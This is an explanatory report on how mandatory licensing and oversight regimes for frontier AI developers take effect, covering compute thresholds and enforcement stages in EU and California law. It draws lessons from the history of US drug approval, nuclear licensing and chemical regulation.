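# How mandatory licensing and oversight of frontier AI developers takes effect over time

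## What a mandatory regime is and how to tell when it has taken effect

Mandatory oversight of frontier AI developers consists of laws that impose duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Depending on the law, these companies, known as frontier developers, may have to publish how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents to a government office, list their models on a government register, admit outside auditors, or get permission before releasing a model. The European Union, China, South Korea and a few American states have enacted such duties since 2023. The duties differ considerably in how much they require and how soon anyone can enforce them.

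A regime is mandatory if a public authority can compel or punish a company that ignores it. This excludes much of what governments do with AI companies. According to a Hoover Institution paper, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, but expressly barred anyone from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers may follow that framework closely, but they can leave it without breaking the law.

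"Taking effect" is vaguer. A legislature can pass a law that binds nobody for two years. Companies can have a legal duty before any official has the power to enforce it, and officials with full enforcement powers may never use them.

### Five forms of oversight

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as proposals for the United States, and concede that the boundaries between them often blur. To tell them apart in practice, it helps to ask who has to act first and what happens if the authority never answers.

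A disclosure duty, the lightest form of mandatory regime, requires a developer to publish or report information, after which it can proceed. California's Senate Bill 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in the AI legislation database AGORA, 2025) is mostly of this type. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model, but it doesn't have to wait for the state to respond. It risks penalties later if someone finds that the report is missing or materially false.

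Guha and colleagues use "registration" for giving information to the government and "disclosure" for giving it to the public. Registration must usually also come before the regulated activity. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and may do no covered work before registering. The registrant still acts first and can proceed if the authority does not respond, but acting without having filed is itself a breach. A regime's name does not reliably show whether it works this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before it "registers" a pesticide, so that registration is effectively a licence, and in China the authority that receives an AI company's filing can refuse it.

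An independent audit brings in an outside body to check the developer's compliance. The developer has to act first by opening its records to the auditor. Unless the law makes a clean audit a condition of release, silence from the authority doesn't delay the developer, but it can still make audits harder because auditors need a standard to audit against. New York City meant to require bias audits of AI hiring tools from January 2023, but Guha and colleagues recount that it delayed enforcement twice after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. There may also be too few auditors. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

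Pre-release approval reverses the default: the developer must apply, and cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. American vaccine makers work under such a rule. They submit their clinical studies, manufacturing details and draft labelling to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they cannot sell the vaccine until the agency has reviewed the file and, in some cases, inspected the plant. A legislature can soften this rule by treating an application as granted if the regulator doesn't answer within a set number of days, which brings approval close to registration with a waiting period.

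A licence to operate covers a company or an activity, whereas an approval covers one product. The company may not begin until the authority grants the licence, and the authority can later revoke it. For AI, the licensed activity could start long before a model's release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and argues for the development licence partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. It would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process further, into the computing cluster, the training run and deployment. Under this scheme, Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

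Stricter forms require more work from the authority. Under a disclosure rule, the developer collects the information, and officials can write the rule without knowing much about how models work, although they need to know more to check the answers. Licensing needs an agency, eligibility criteria and tests, which will take "months, if not years" to establish, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the Guha article. The agency must also decide how large a model update has to be before the developer must reapply.

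### Whom a law covers

Legislators have used three tests to decide which companies a law covers: the amount of computation used in training, the company's revenue, and designation by the authority.

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings its provider under the heavier of two sets of duties. California draws its line at 10^26. For some large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, accepts a rule of thumb:

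C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.

Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

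C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The developer therefore has the heavier duties in the EU, but this model does not make it a frontier developer in California. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates, which here gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, and both classifications hold across that range. With the same number of parameters, the company would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

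The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. One of its examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. At those values, the hypothetical run would take about 20 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 20,000 chips. An authority that knows how much hardware a company rented can therefore roughly check a declared figure.

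Deciding which computation to count is harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. The guidelines exclude safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a large "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. This last exclusion means that quite capable models can stay below the threshold. California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so a model can cross 10^26 operations well after its first release. The model in the example would reach that threshold after another 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

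In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) rank compute below a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk, and they consider even capabilities imperfect. They favour compute because it is relatively easy to measure. This advantage is smaller for people outside the company, because most well-known commercial developers did not publish how much compute they used, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). The paper adds that researchers have a strong incentive to find methods that need less computation. If they succeed, a fixed compute threshold will miss models that its drafters meant to catch.

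Revenue is easier to verify and serves another purpose, sparing small companies. California reserves its fuller duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers can train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still face only the lighter duties, mainly publishing a basic transparency report and reporting any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

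Designation lets an authority name a model whether or not it meets a numerical threshold. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Designation is the most flexible of the tests and the only one that requires the authority to act first. If the authority does nothing, a model below the threshold may escape the heavier duties, however capable it is.

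### The stages of taking effect

A regime usually passes through seven stages, though some regimes stop partway.

1. Proposal: someone publishes a bill or a draft rule. It binds nobody.
2. Enactment: the legislature passes the law, or the government issues the regulation.
3. Application date: the duties become binding.
4. Enforcement date: the authority may first compel or penalise.
5. First formal demand: the authority uses a legal power against a company, for instance by ordering it to hand over documents.
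6. First sanction: the authority or a court imposes a fine, an order or some other penalty.
7. Change in conduct: companies do something that they would not have done without the law. This can happen at any point, including before enactment.

The application and enforcement dates often coincide, but in the EU they were a year apart. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, while the Commission's powers to demand information, order a recall and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission wrote that the lack of these powers did not "put into question the applicability of the obligations". A company that ignored the duties during that year was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, an arrangement lawyers call grandfathering.

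The enforcement lag is the time from the application date to the first formal sanction. The EU's statute rules out a lag shorter than twelve months. If a regime has not yet issued a sanction, its lag can only be given as a minimum, the time elapsed so far, so an average that includes only regimes with sanctions will be too short. A long lag may mean that every company complied or that nobody checked. The date of the first formal demand helps to separate the two, since an authority that has never asked for a document is unlikely to know whether companies complied.

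### Three measures of uptake

People who say that AI regulation is spreading may mean that there are more laws, that those laws cover more companies, or that companies are changing what they do, and any of these can happen without the others.

Counting laws is the easiest way to tell whether a regime has taken effect, but also the least informative, because a law can pass and apply to almost no one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, observed that the threshold in the American executive order then in force, 10^26 operations, was above the frontier at the time, while the EU's was at the frontier.

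The number of companies covered can then rise without new legislation as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10^25 operations by April 2025, and 2 had exceeded 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). One company may train several of these models, so the number of companies will rise more slowly. That number can also fall, because the Commission can amend the EU's threshold as the technology develops, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

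Coverage is weak evidence about conduct. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, with penalties that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found almost 55% of a sample of trials in breach, and report that officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health still shied away from punitive action. That regime is a success by the first two measures. The wider evidence on disclosure is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite a study of company accounts that found the benefits concentrated in places that had strengthened enforcement at the same time, and a study of hedge funds that found benefits without enforcement where the customers were sophisticated.

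Conduct is the most important measure and the hardest to interpret, because it requires guessing what companies would have done without the law. In the findings of SB 53, for example, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice voluntarily, and gave inconsistent reporting as its reason to legislate. A framework published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law worked. Better evidence would be a framework from a company that had never issued one, or a postponed release that the company can trace to a legal duty.

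### What older regimes can stand in for

By December 2026 the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for sixteen months, and China's filing requirement, the oldest of the AI regimes, was just over three years old. That is long enough to observe first deadlines and perhaps first penalties, but too short to learn whether an authority keeps its expert staff, whether exemptions for older products ever end, or whether the regulated companies come to steer the regulator. Industry influence over the regulator is a known hazard of licensing. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a greater likelihood that a state licenses health care occupations.

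The only evidence on these questions comes from other industries, including drugs, nuclear power, chemicals and data protection. Their records are most useful for showing how institutions behave, such as how long an agency takes to write workable standards or impose its first serious penalty. Financial audits, for example, date back to the mid-nineteenth century, but the United States standardised financial accounting only in the twentieth, after the crash of 1929 led regulators to make audits compulsory for public companies. Standards for an AI audit duty enacted today might come sooner, but there is no strong reason to expect them within a year or two.

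The comparison is much weaker on anything that depends on the product. A reactor design or a drug stays fixed for years after approval, while developers change their models often. Regulators test cars by simulating the kinds of crashes cars have, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses to simulate. The FDA had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024, but each of those has a stated medical purpose. A developer also cannot recall a model once it has published the parameters, whereas a drug manufacturer can recall a bad batch of pills.

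The regimes with long records are also a selected group, because legislatures chose to create and keep them, often for technologies that had already done visible harm. In 2010 a laboratory's announcement of a synthetic organism prompted a congressional hearing, fears of home-made bioweapons and calls for urgent regulation. According to Guha and colleagues, the hype died down and the feared disasters did not happen. Episodes like this leave no licensing regime to study. The long records can therefore show how compulsory oversight develops once a government has committed to it, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the commitment was needed.

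## Drug approval and nuclear licensing in the United States, 1906 to 2012

Current proposals for licensing AI developers cite the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as models. The FDA must approve a drug before anyone may sell it, and the NRC must approve a reactor before anyone may run it. American drug companies could sell almost any product until Congress added controls, mainly in 1938 and 1962. Nuclear power, by contrast, began as a government monopoly, and the licensing law of 1954 loosened control by letting private companies in.

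### From seizing drugs to approving them

The first federal drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned adulterated and misbranded medicines from interstate commerce but did not require manufacturers to submit anything before selling them. The government had to prove that a label was false and misleading before it could take a drug off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). After officials seized a worthless cancer treatment in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about effectiveness. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller meant to defraud, so prosecutors had to show that he knew the product was useless. In one case, a jury found for a former shirt salesman who promoted an extract of horsetail weed, even though prosecutors produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

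A bill to replace the Act reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In September 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had until then taken safely as tablets or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which was legal. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons; the victims had drunk the rest. The agency could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that it contained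 alcohol, which it did not, so it was misbranded.

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first reports of deaths. Manufacturers now had to apply to the FDA and show that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not act within a set period, the application took effect automatically. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, gives the statutory maximum as 180 days. A shortage of reviewers therefore favoured applicants, because the FDA could stop a dangerous drug only if it found the danger before the deadline.

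Congress reversed the default in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on critics' allegations that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs and selling them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Peltzman doubts that the hearings would have produced a law without thalidomide, a German sleeping pill that doctors linked to thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. The amendments required companies to prove from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, brought clinical trials under the FDA's control, and removed the time limit, so that a drug stayed off the market if the agency did not answer.

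An FDA history remarks that 1938 was neither the first nor the last time Congress passed a public health bill only after a therapeutic disaster. In both 1938 and 1962, the legislative work had begun years before the disaster. The disaster determined when Congress acted, but what it enacted came largely from that earlier work. The 1938 law suited the harm that prompted it, since a few simple animal tests would have exposed the elixir. The 1962 amendments were a poor fit, because thalidomide's problem was safety and the most important new requirement was proof of effectiveness. The FDA had also kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, and its review was still unfinished when the birth defects came to light. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who argue that the 1962 amendments would not have kept the drug off the market. The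 new rules on clinical trials were more relevant, because companies had given thalidomide to some American doctors for experimental use with little supervision. If an AI accident leads to a licensing law, Congress may likewise pass whatever bill is already available, whether or not it would have prevented the accident.

Removing the time limit shifted the burden of a slow review from the FDA to companies and patients. Complaints about delays followed, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees. Meadows reports that the fees let the FDA increase its new-drug review staff by 60%. In return, the FDA agreed to targets, including a ten-month limit for reviewing new-drug applications by 2002. A drug isn't automatically approved when the FDA misses a target, so the 1962 default remained. But the agency needed more staff to keep to a timetable, and it paid for them with money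 from the companies whose products they review.

### Drugs already on sale

The 1962 amendments also required the FDA to review every drug it had approved for safety alone since 1938 and decide whether it worked. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment, which began only in April 1966, three and a half years after the law passed, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013). The Academy's experts took until 1969 to assess more than 3,400 products, which together carried over 16,000 claims.

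The FDA then had to turn these opinions into legal decisions, which took much longer. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, and 167 were still pending. Nearly a third of the drugs that had passed the old safety check failed the new test, and some had stayed on sale for two decades after Congress changed the standard. The drugs found ineffective had not necessarily been withdrawn by 1984, because a company could ask for a hearing and FDA policy lets a drug stay on the market while its case is open. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* includes amphetamines for obesity, which were still awaiting a decision on a hearing request in a docket numbered from 1979. A few cases remained open in August 2022, almost sixty years after the amendments.

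Companies also sold products without an approved application. Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs* reports an FDA estimate that about 1,800 of these were still under the effectiveness review. About 950 more fell under neither the review nor the exemption for grandfathered drugs, though the FDA believed that many of these needed no application. Companies had sold one older drug, adrenal cortical extract, as a treatment for Addison's disease since the early 1930s, before any approval law existed. FDA action took it off the market in 1978. At a congressman's request, the audit office of Congress then examined whether the FDA had acted properly (GAO, 1981).

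Removing an old product is therefore much harder than refusing a new one. A drug on sale has patients, doctors who prescribe it and a company with a right to be heard, and all of them gain from delay if the drug can stay on sale in the meantime. The EU's August 2027 deadline for older AI models looks short compared with this record, but AI models are replaced quickly, so there may be fewer old ones to argue over.

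### The dispute over what the 1962 law cost

Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether the amendments had left consumers better off. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs built on a single compound that nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing compounds, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

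A fall after a law is not necessarily a fall because of it, so Peltzman needed an estimate of what companies would have done otherwise. He assumed that they want a certain number of compounds on the market, depending on how large they expect the market to be, and that each year they close a fixed share of the gap between that number and the compounds already available. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, his equation is:

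n = −2990 + 471.4X + 45.6P − 0.672N

Here n is the number of new compounds in a given year, and N is the number introduced between 1945 and the previous year. X is the logarithm of prescriptions sold outside hospitals, and P is the logarithm of real spending on physicians' services. Both X and P use three-year averages centred two years earlier, since a new drug then took about two years to develop. A larger market raises n, and a larger N lowers it. The coefficient of 0.672 means companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year.

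Peltzman then put the market figures for the years after 1962 into the equation. It predicted about 41 new compounds a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He weighed the benefits patients had lost on effective drugs against the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

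A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive says that attempts to judge whether drug approval was too strict or too lax met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from the policy community. It adds that any answer depends partly on values that people may not share and cannot easily quantify. Economists also proposed other explanations for the decline. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, for example, or thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required.

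The forecast is the most doubtful step in Peltzman's method. It rests on fifteen years of data, and the annual number of new compounds had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The equation models that drop as part of a normal cycle and predicts a recovery to more than 40 a year. If that prediction is right, the law reduced the number of new drugs by 25 a year. The estimated reduction falls to about 11 a year if the industry would have stayed at its 1962 level.

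Peltzman's best answer is a comparison with Britain, where researchers faced the same scientific limits and the public had the same reasons to fear thalidomide. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His equation implies a fall of 66% over the later period. He argues that the British comparison understates the damage, because British companies also dropped drugs that they could not profitably take through American approval. Even without allowing for this, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the law had no effect.

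Fewer drugs might still be a good result if companies had dropped only the poor ones. The remaining drugs would then be expected to sell more on average, but Peltzman found no strong evidence that they did. His tax figure doesn't measure the amendments' overall effect, because it leaves out any gain in safety, which he treated in a separate study. A later National Bureau of Economic Research paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, applies similar accounting to newer cases and finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. This supports the view that delaying a valuable product does serious harm, but it can't settle how many drugs the 1962 law prevented. The amendments probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, but the size of the net loss remains uncertain.

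### Promoter and regulator in one agency

Unlike the drug regulator, the nuclear regulator was also responsible for building up the industry it licensed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactors to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: to continue making weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power, and to protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. They were historians at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so their criticism of the AEC carries some weight. They call their account of the years after 1979 tentative.

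The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company first submitted a safety analysis of its planned reactor and, if the AEC accepted it, received a construction permit. When the plant was complete, the AEC checked that it fully met the safety requirements and then issued an operating licence, which allowed the company to load fuel and start operating. At either step, the project stopped if the AEC did nothing. But the first step did not require final technical data, only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk to the public. Difficult questions could therefore wait until the second step, when the company had already spent most of the money. Licensing the training and release of an AI model separately could cause the same delay in resolving difficult questions.

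In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers understood this design much less well than conventional ones, and the AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run safely at the site. While staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, which they labelled "conditional". One commissioner in the majority admitted that the commission would not ordinarily have issued it, but said that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC also refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

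Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel's reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were part of a law it badly wanted. Under that law, the government would insure reactor owners for $500 million beyond the $60 million that private insurers offered. Congressional staff had also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. An AI licensing agency would probably face that problem too.

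Then the industry grew much faster than its regulator. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each person had nearly five times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The AEC was also approving larger reactors than anyone had experience running. By the time the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey opened in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger ones.

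The worst consequence of the AEC's double role came in 1970 and 1971, when small-scale tests suggested that the emergency cooling in American reactors might not work. In the tests, about 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break that had caused the leak. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, with a core 9 inches long instead of 144, so the results were far from conclusive. But the AEC kept them from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it wrote interim safety rules. It was under pressure to license plants faster and was seeking President Nixon's support for breeder reactors. It had already diverted money to breeder reactors from research on the safety of existing designs. When the results came out, critics called for a halt to licensing. The hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

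Congress split the AEC in 1974, after the agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power for twenty years. Critics of nuclear power had long demanded the split, but the immediate reason was the Arab oil embargo. Nixon had asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion. Walker and Wellock think the split made safety decisions harder to override.

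The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no duty to promote the industry, but it still had to decide when a shutdown was worth its cost, and suspicions about its priorities continued. In 2001 it told owners of one type of reactor to check certain nozzles for cracks by the end of the year, then let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run until 16 February 2002. The delayed inspection uncovered a different problem, a football-sized hole that corrosion had made in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had considered the owner's financial losses instead of putting safety first. The commissioners called this unfair, since the staff had not known about the corrosion when they allowed the delay.

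### Three Mile Island and the combined licence

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant and cut the emergency water supply to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks rather than small faults that operators could misread. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the information or passed it on. The NRC set up an office to do so after the accident. Incident reports like those AI laws now require are useful only if the authority has staff to compare them.

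The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences. It resumed them for fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980, and in August it granted the first full-power licence since the accident. It tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. Although Congress pressed it on emergency planning, the NRC made these changes mostly through its own rules. It did not need a new licensing statute because the 1954 Act had already given it broad powers. Congress had passed that Act mainly to keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union and Britain, not in response to a reactor accident.

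The emergency-planning rule covered reactors already in operation as well as those under construction. The NRC could apply a new rule to existing plants far more easily than the FDA could re-examine old drugs, because it had around 100 plants to deal with instead of thousands of products, and each plant depended on a licence that the agency supervised continuously. The licences ran for 40 years, a period that Congress had based on the accounting life of fossil-fuel plants. The NRC later allowed extensions of up to 20 years.

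By then the process had become much slower. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960. The plant cost about $39 million. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, applied in 1973, received its operating licence in 1990 and cost over $6 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much per megawatt. Regulation was only part of the reason. Seabrook's owners also faced lawsuits and demonstrations, and Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. In a 1994 report for the industry, consultants nevertheless blamed the NRC for making nuclear power too expensive to compete. But utilities had placed no new orders since 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so neither the accident nor the rules that followed it can have started the decline.

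In 1989 the NRC introduced an alternative to the two-step process. According to an NRC timeline, the new rule combined the construction permit and the operating licence, and let the agency approve sites and standard designs in advance. Companies would no longer have to finish a plant before learning whether they could run it, but they had to submit an essentially complete design at the start. The commissioners, the staff and the reactor makers argued for a long time over how much detail that required.

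The NRC granted the first combined licence in February 2012, 23 years after the rule. It went to two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* uses as its example of the new route. Review took up less than half of the 23 years. Reactors were expensive to build compared with other power plants, and through the 1990s it seemed doubtful that anyone would order one. The combined licence may well have been the better procedure from the start, but the NRC had little chance to test it for most of two decades. Interest returned with rising demand for electricity, concern about climate change and the federal loan guarantees of 2005, and by June 2009 the NRC had 18 applications covering 28 reactors. Efforts to reform the agency continued, and *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces them up to a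 2024 statute and a later executive order.

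## Chemical safety, data protection and platform law, 1976 to 2025

Two American laws on chemicals and two European laws on data and online platforms mostly let businesses carry on while officials worked through their files. When the authority was slow, the public went without the protection that the legislature had promised. Drug companies and reactor owners, by contrast, had to wait for an official to approve their product, so they bore much of the burden of delay. Under all four chemical, data and platform laws, the duties were binding months to decades before the authority made much use of its powers.

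### Old chemicals and the burden of proof

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to demand safety tests on industrial chemicals and to restrict dangerous ones. The Act grandfathered the chemicals already in commerce, which numbered about 62,000 when the EPA began its reviews in the late 1970s, so companies could keep making them without giving the agency any health or environmental data. When Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, it told the FDA to review every drug approved since 1938, but TSCA required no comparable review of existing chemicals.

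The EPA could order tests of a chemical only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and exposed many people to it. The agency often lacked the data to make such a finding without the tests. *Toxic Substances* (1991), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals by June 1991, about one in every 2,800 of those on the market when the reviews began.

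Restricting a chemical took much stronger evidence. The EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable, which it understood to require an extensive cost-benefit analysis, and then choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. In 2009 testimony, GAO counted five existing chemicals that the EPA had regulated in this way since 1976. That count overstates the EPA's use of this power, because Congress had ordered the rule on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), and three of the other rules were narrow, banning one type of use or controlling how a company disposed of its waste.

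The fifth substance was asbestos. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule to phase out almost all products containing it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not supported it with "substantial evidence". Asbestos is a known human carcinogen, and the European Union and several other countries have largely banned it. Since the EPA could not meet the burden of proof for asbestos, it had little hope of meeting it for chemicals that scientists understood less well.

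Congress amended the Act in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule, and it must decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. It must also evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, normally within about three years each. Manufacturers of new chemicals could previously start production if the EPA did not object within a set period, but now they must wait for a decision. Congress had made the same change for drugs in 1962.

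In the first decade under the new rules, the regulation of at least one chemical has gone badly. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) describes the case of methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The EPA restricted its use in consumer paint removers in 2019, and that narrow rule survived a court challenge. In 2020 the agency assessed 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk in 47. The next administration scrapped that assessment, and in 2022 the EPA replaced it with a single finding for the chemical as a whole. A 2024 rule then phased out all but 13 uses.

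On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out both the 2022 finding and the 2024 rule. It held that the Act requires a separate finding for each use, that the EPA had wrongly assumed workers wear no protective equipment, and that the agency had treated almost any risk as unreasonable. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) reports that the judges also refused to defer to the EPA's reading of the science. The same court has again struck down a broad restriction on an old chemical, fifty years after the original Act and ten years after Congress lightened the burden. The parties have until 14 December to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

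### The queue for chemical-plant security plans

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department issued its rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in April 2007. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) sets out the route to an approved security plan:

1. A site that holds any of 322 listed chemicals above a set quantity reports its stocks through an online form.
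2. The department makes a first judgement of the risk. By January 2013 it had released about 35,600 of some 40,000 sites at this stage.
3. A site that looks high-risk submits an assessment of its vulnerabilities, and the department places it in one of four tiers.
4. The site submits a security plan that explains how it will meet 18 standards, covering matters such as perimeter security, access control and cyber security.
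5. If the plan looks adequate, the department sends a letter of authorisation and then inspects the site.
6. The department approves the plan or returns it for correction. Later inspections check whether the site has carried it out.

Sites could stay open while they waited. By November 2011, more than four years after the rules came out, the department had not approved a single plan. In an internal memorandum that reached the press the following month, the director of the responsible office wrote that the office could not hire people with the right skills, that its review process was too complicated, and that it had not yet worked out how to inspect for compliance. Congress had meant the standards to let each site choose its own security measures, but the reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan and used the standards as a checklist. Under an interim system, specialists read parts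 of each plan in turn, and one quality reviewer then had to check thousands of plans.

In July 2012 the office switched to teams that read the parts of a plan at the same time. It approved 18 plans by December. Officials expected to reach 30 to 40 a month, and GAO applied that rate to the roughly 3,120 plans that nobody had begun to review:

3,120 ÷ 40 = 78 months, or 6.5 years

3,120 ÷ 30 = 104 months, or 8.7 years

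This is the source of GAO's estimate of seven to nine years, which leaves out about 900 sites that did not yet have a final tier. GAO expected the whole regime, including compliance inspections, to take eight to ten more years to put in place.

The office did much better than that. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), it had approved 362 plans by November 2013, covering about 8% of the regulated sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2014) reports 506 approvals by the following February. At a Senate hearing reported by The Hill, Senator Tom Coburn still expected the work to take another three years. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) found that the office had averaged 85 approvals a month in 2014, and estimated that the 929 plans still waiting would take nine to twelve months. GAO (2018) reported that the backlog was gone.

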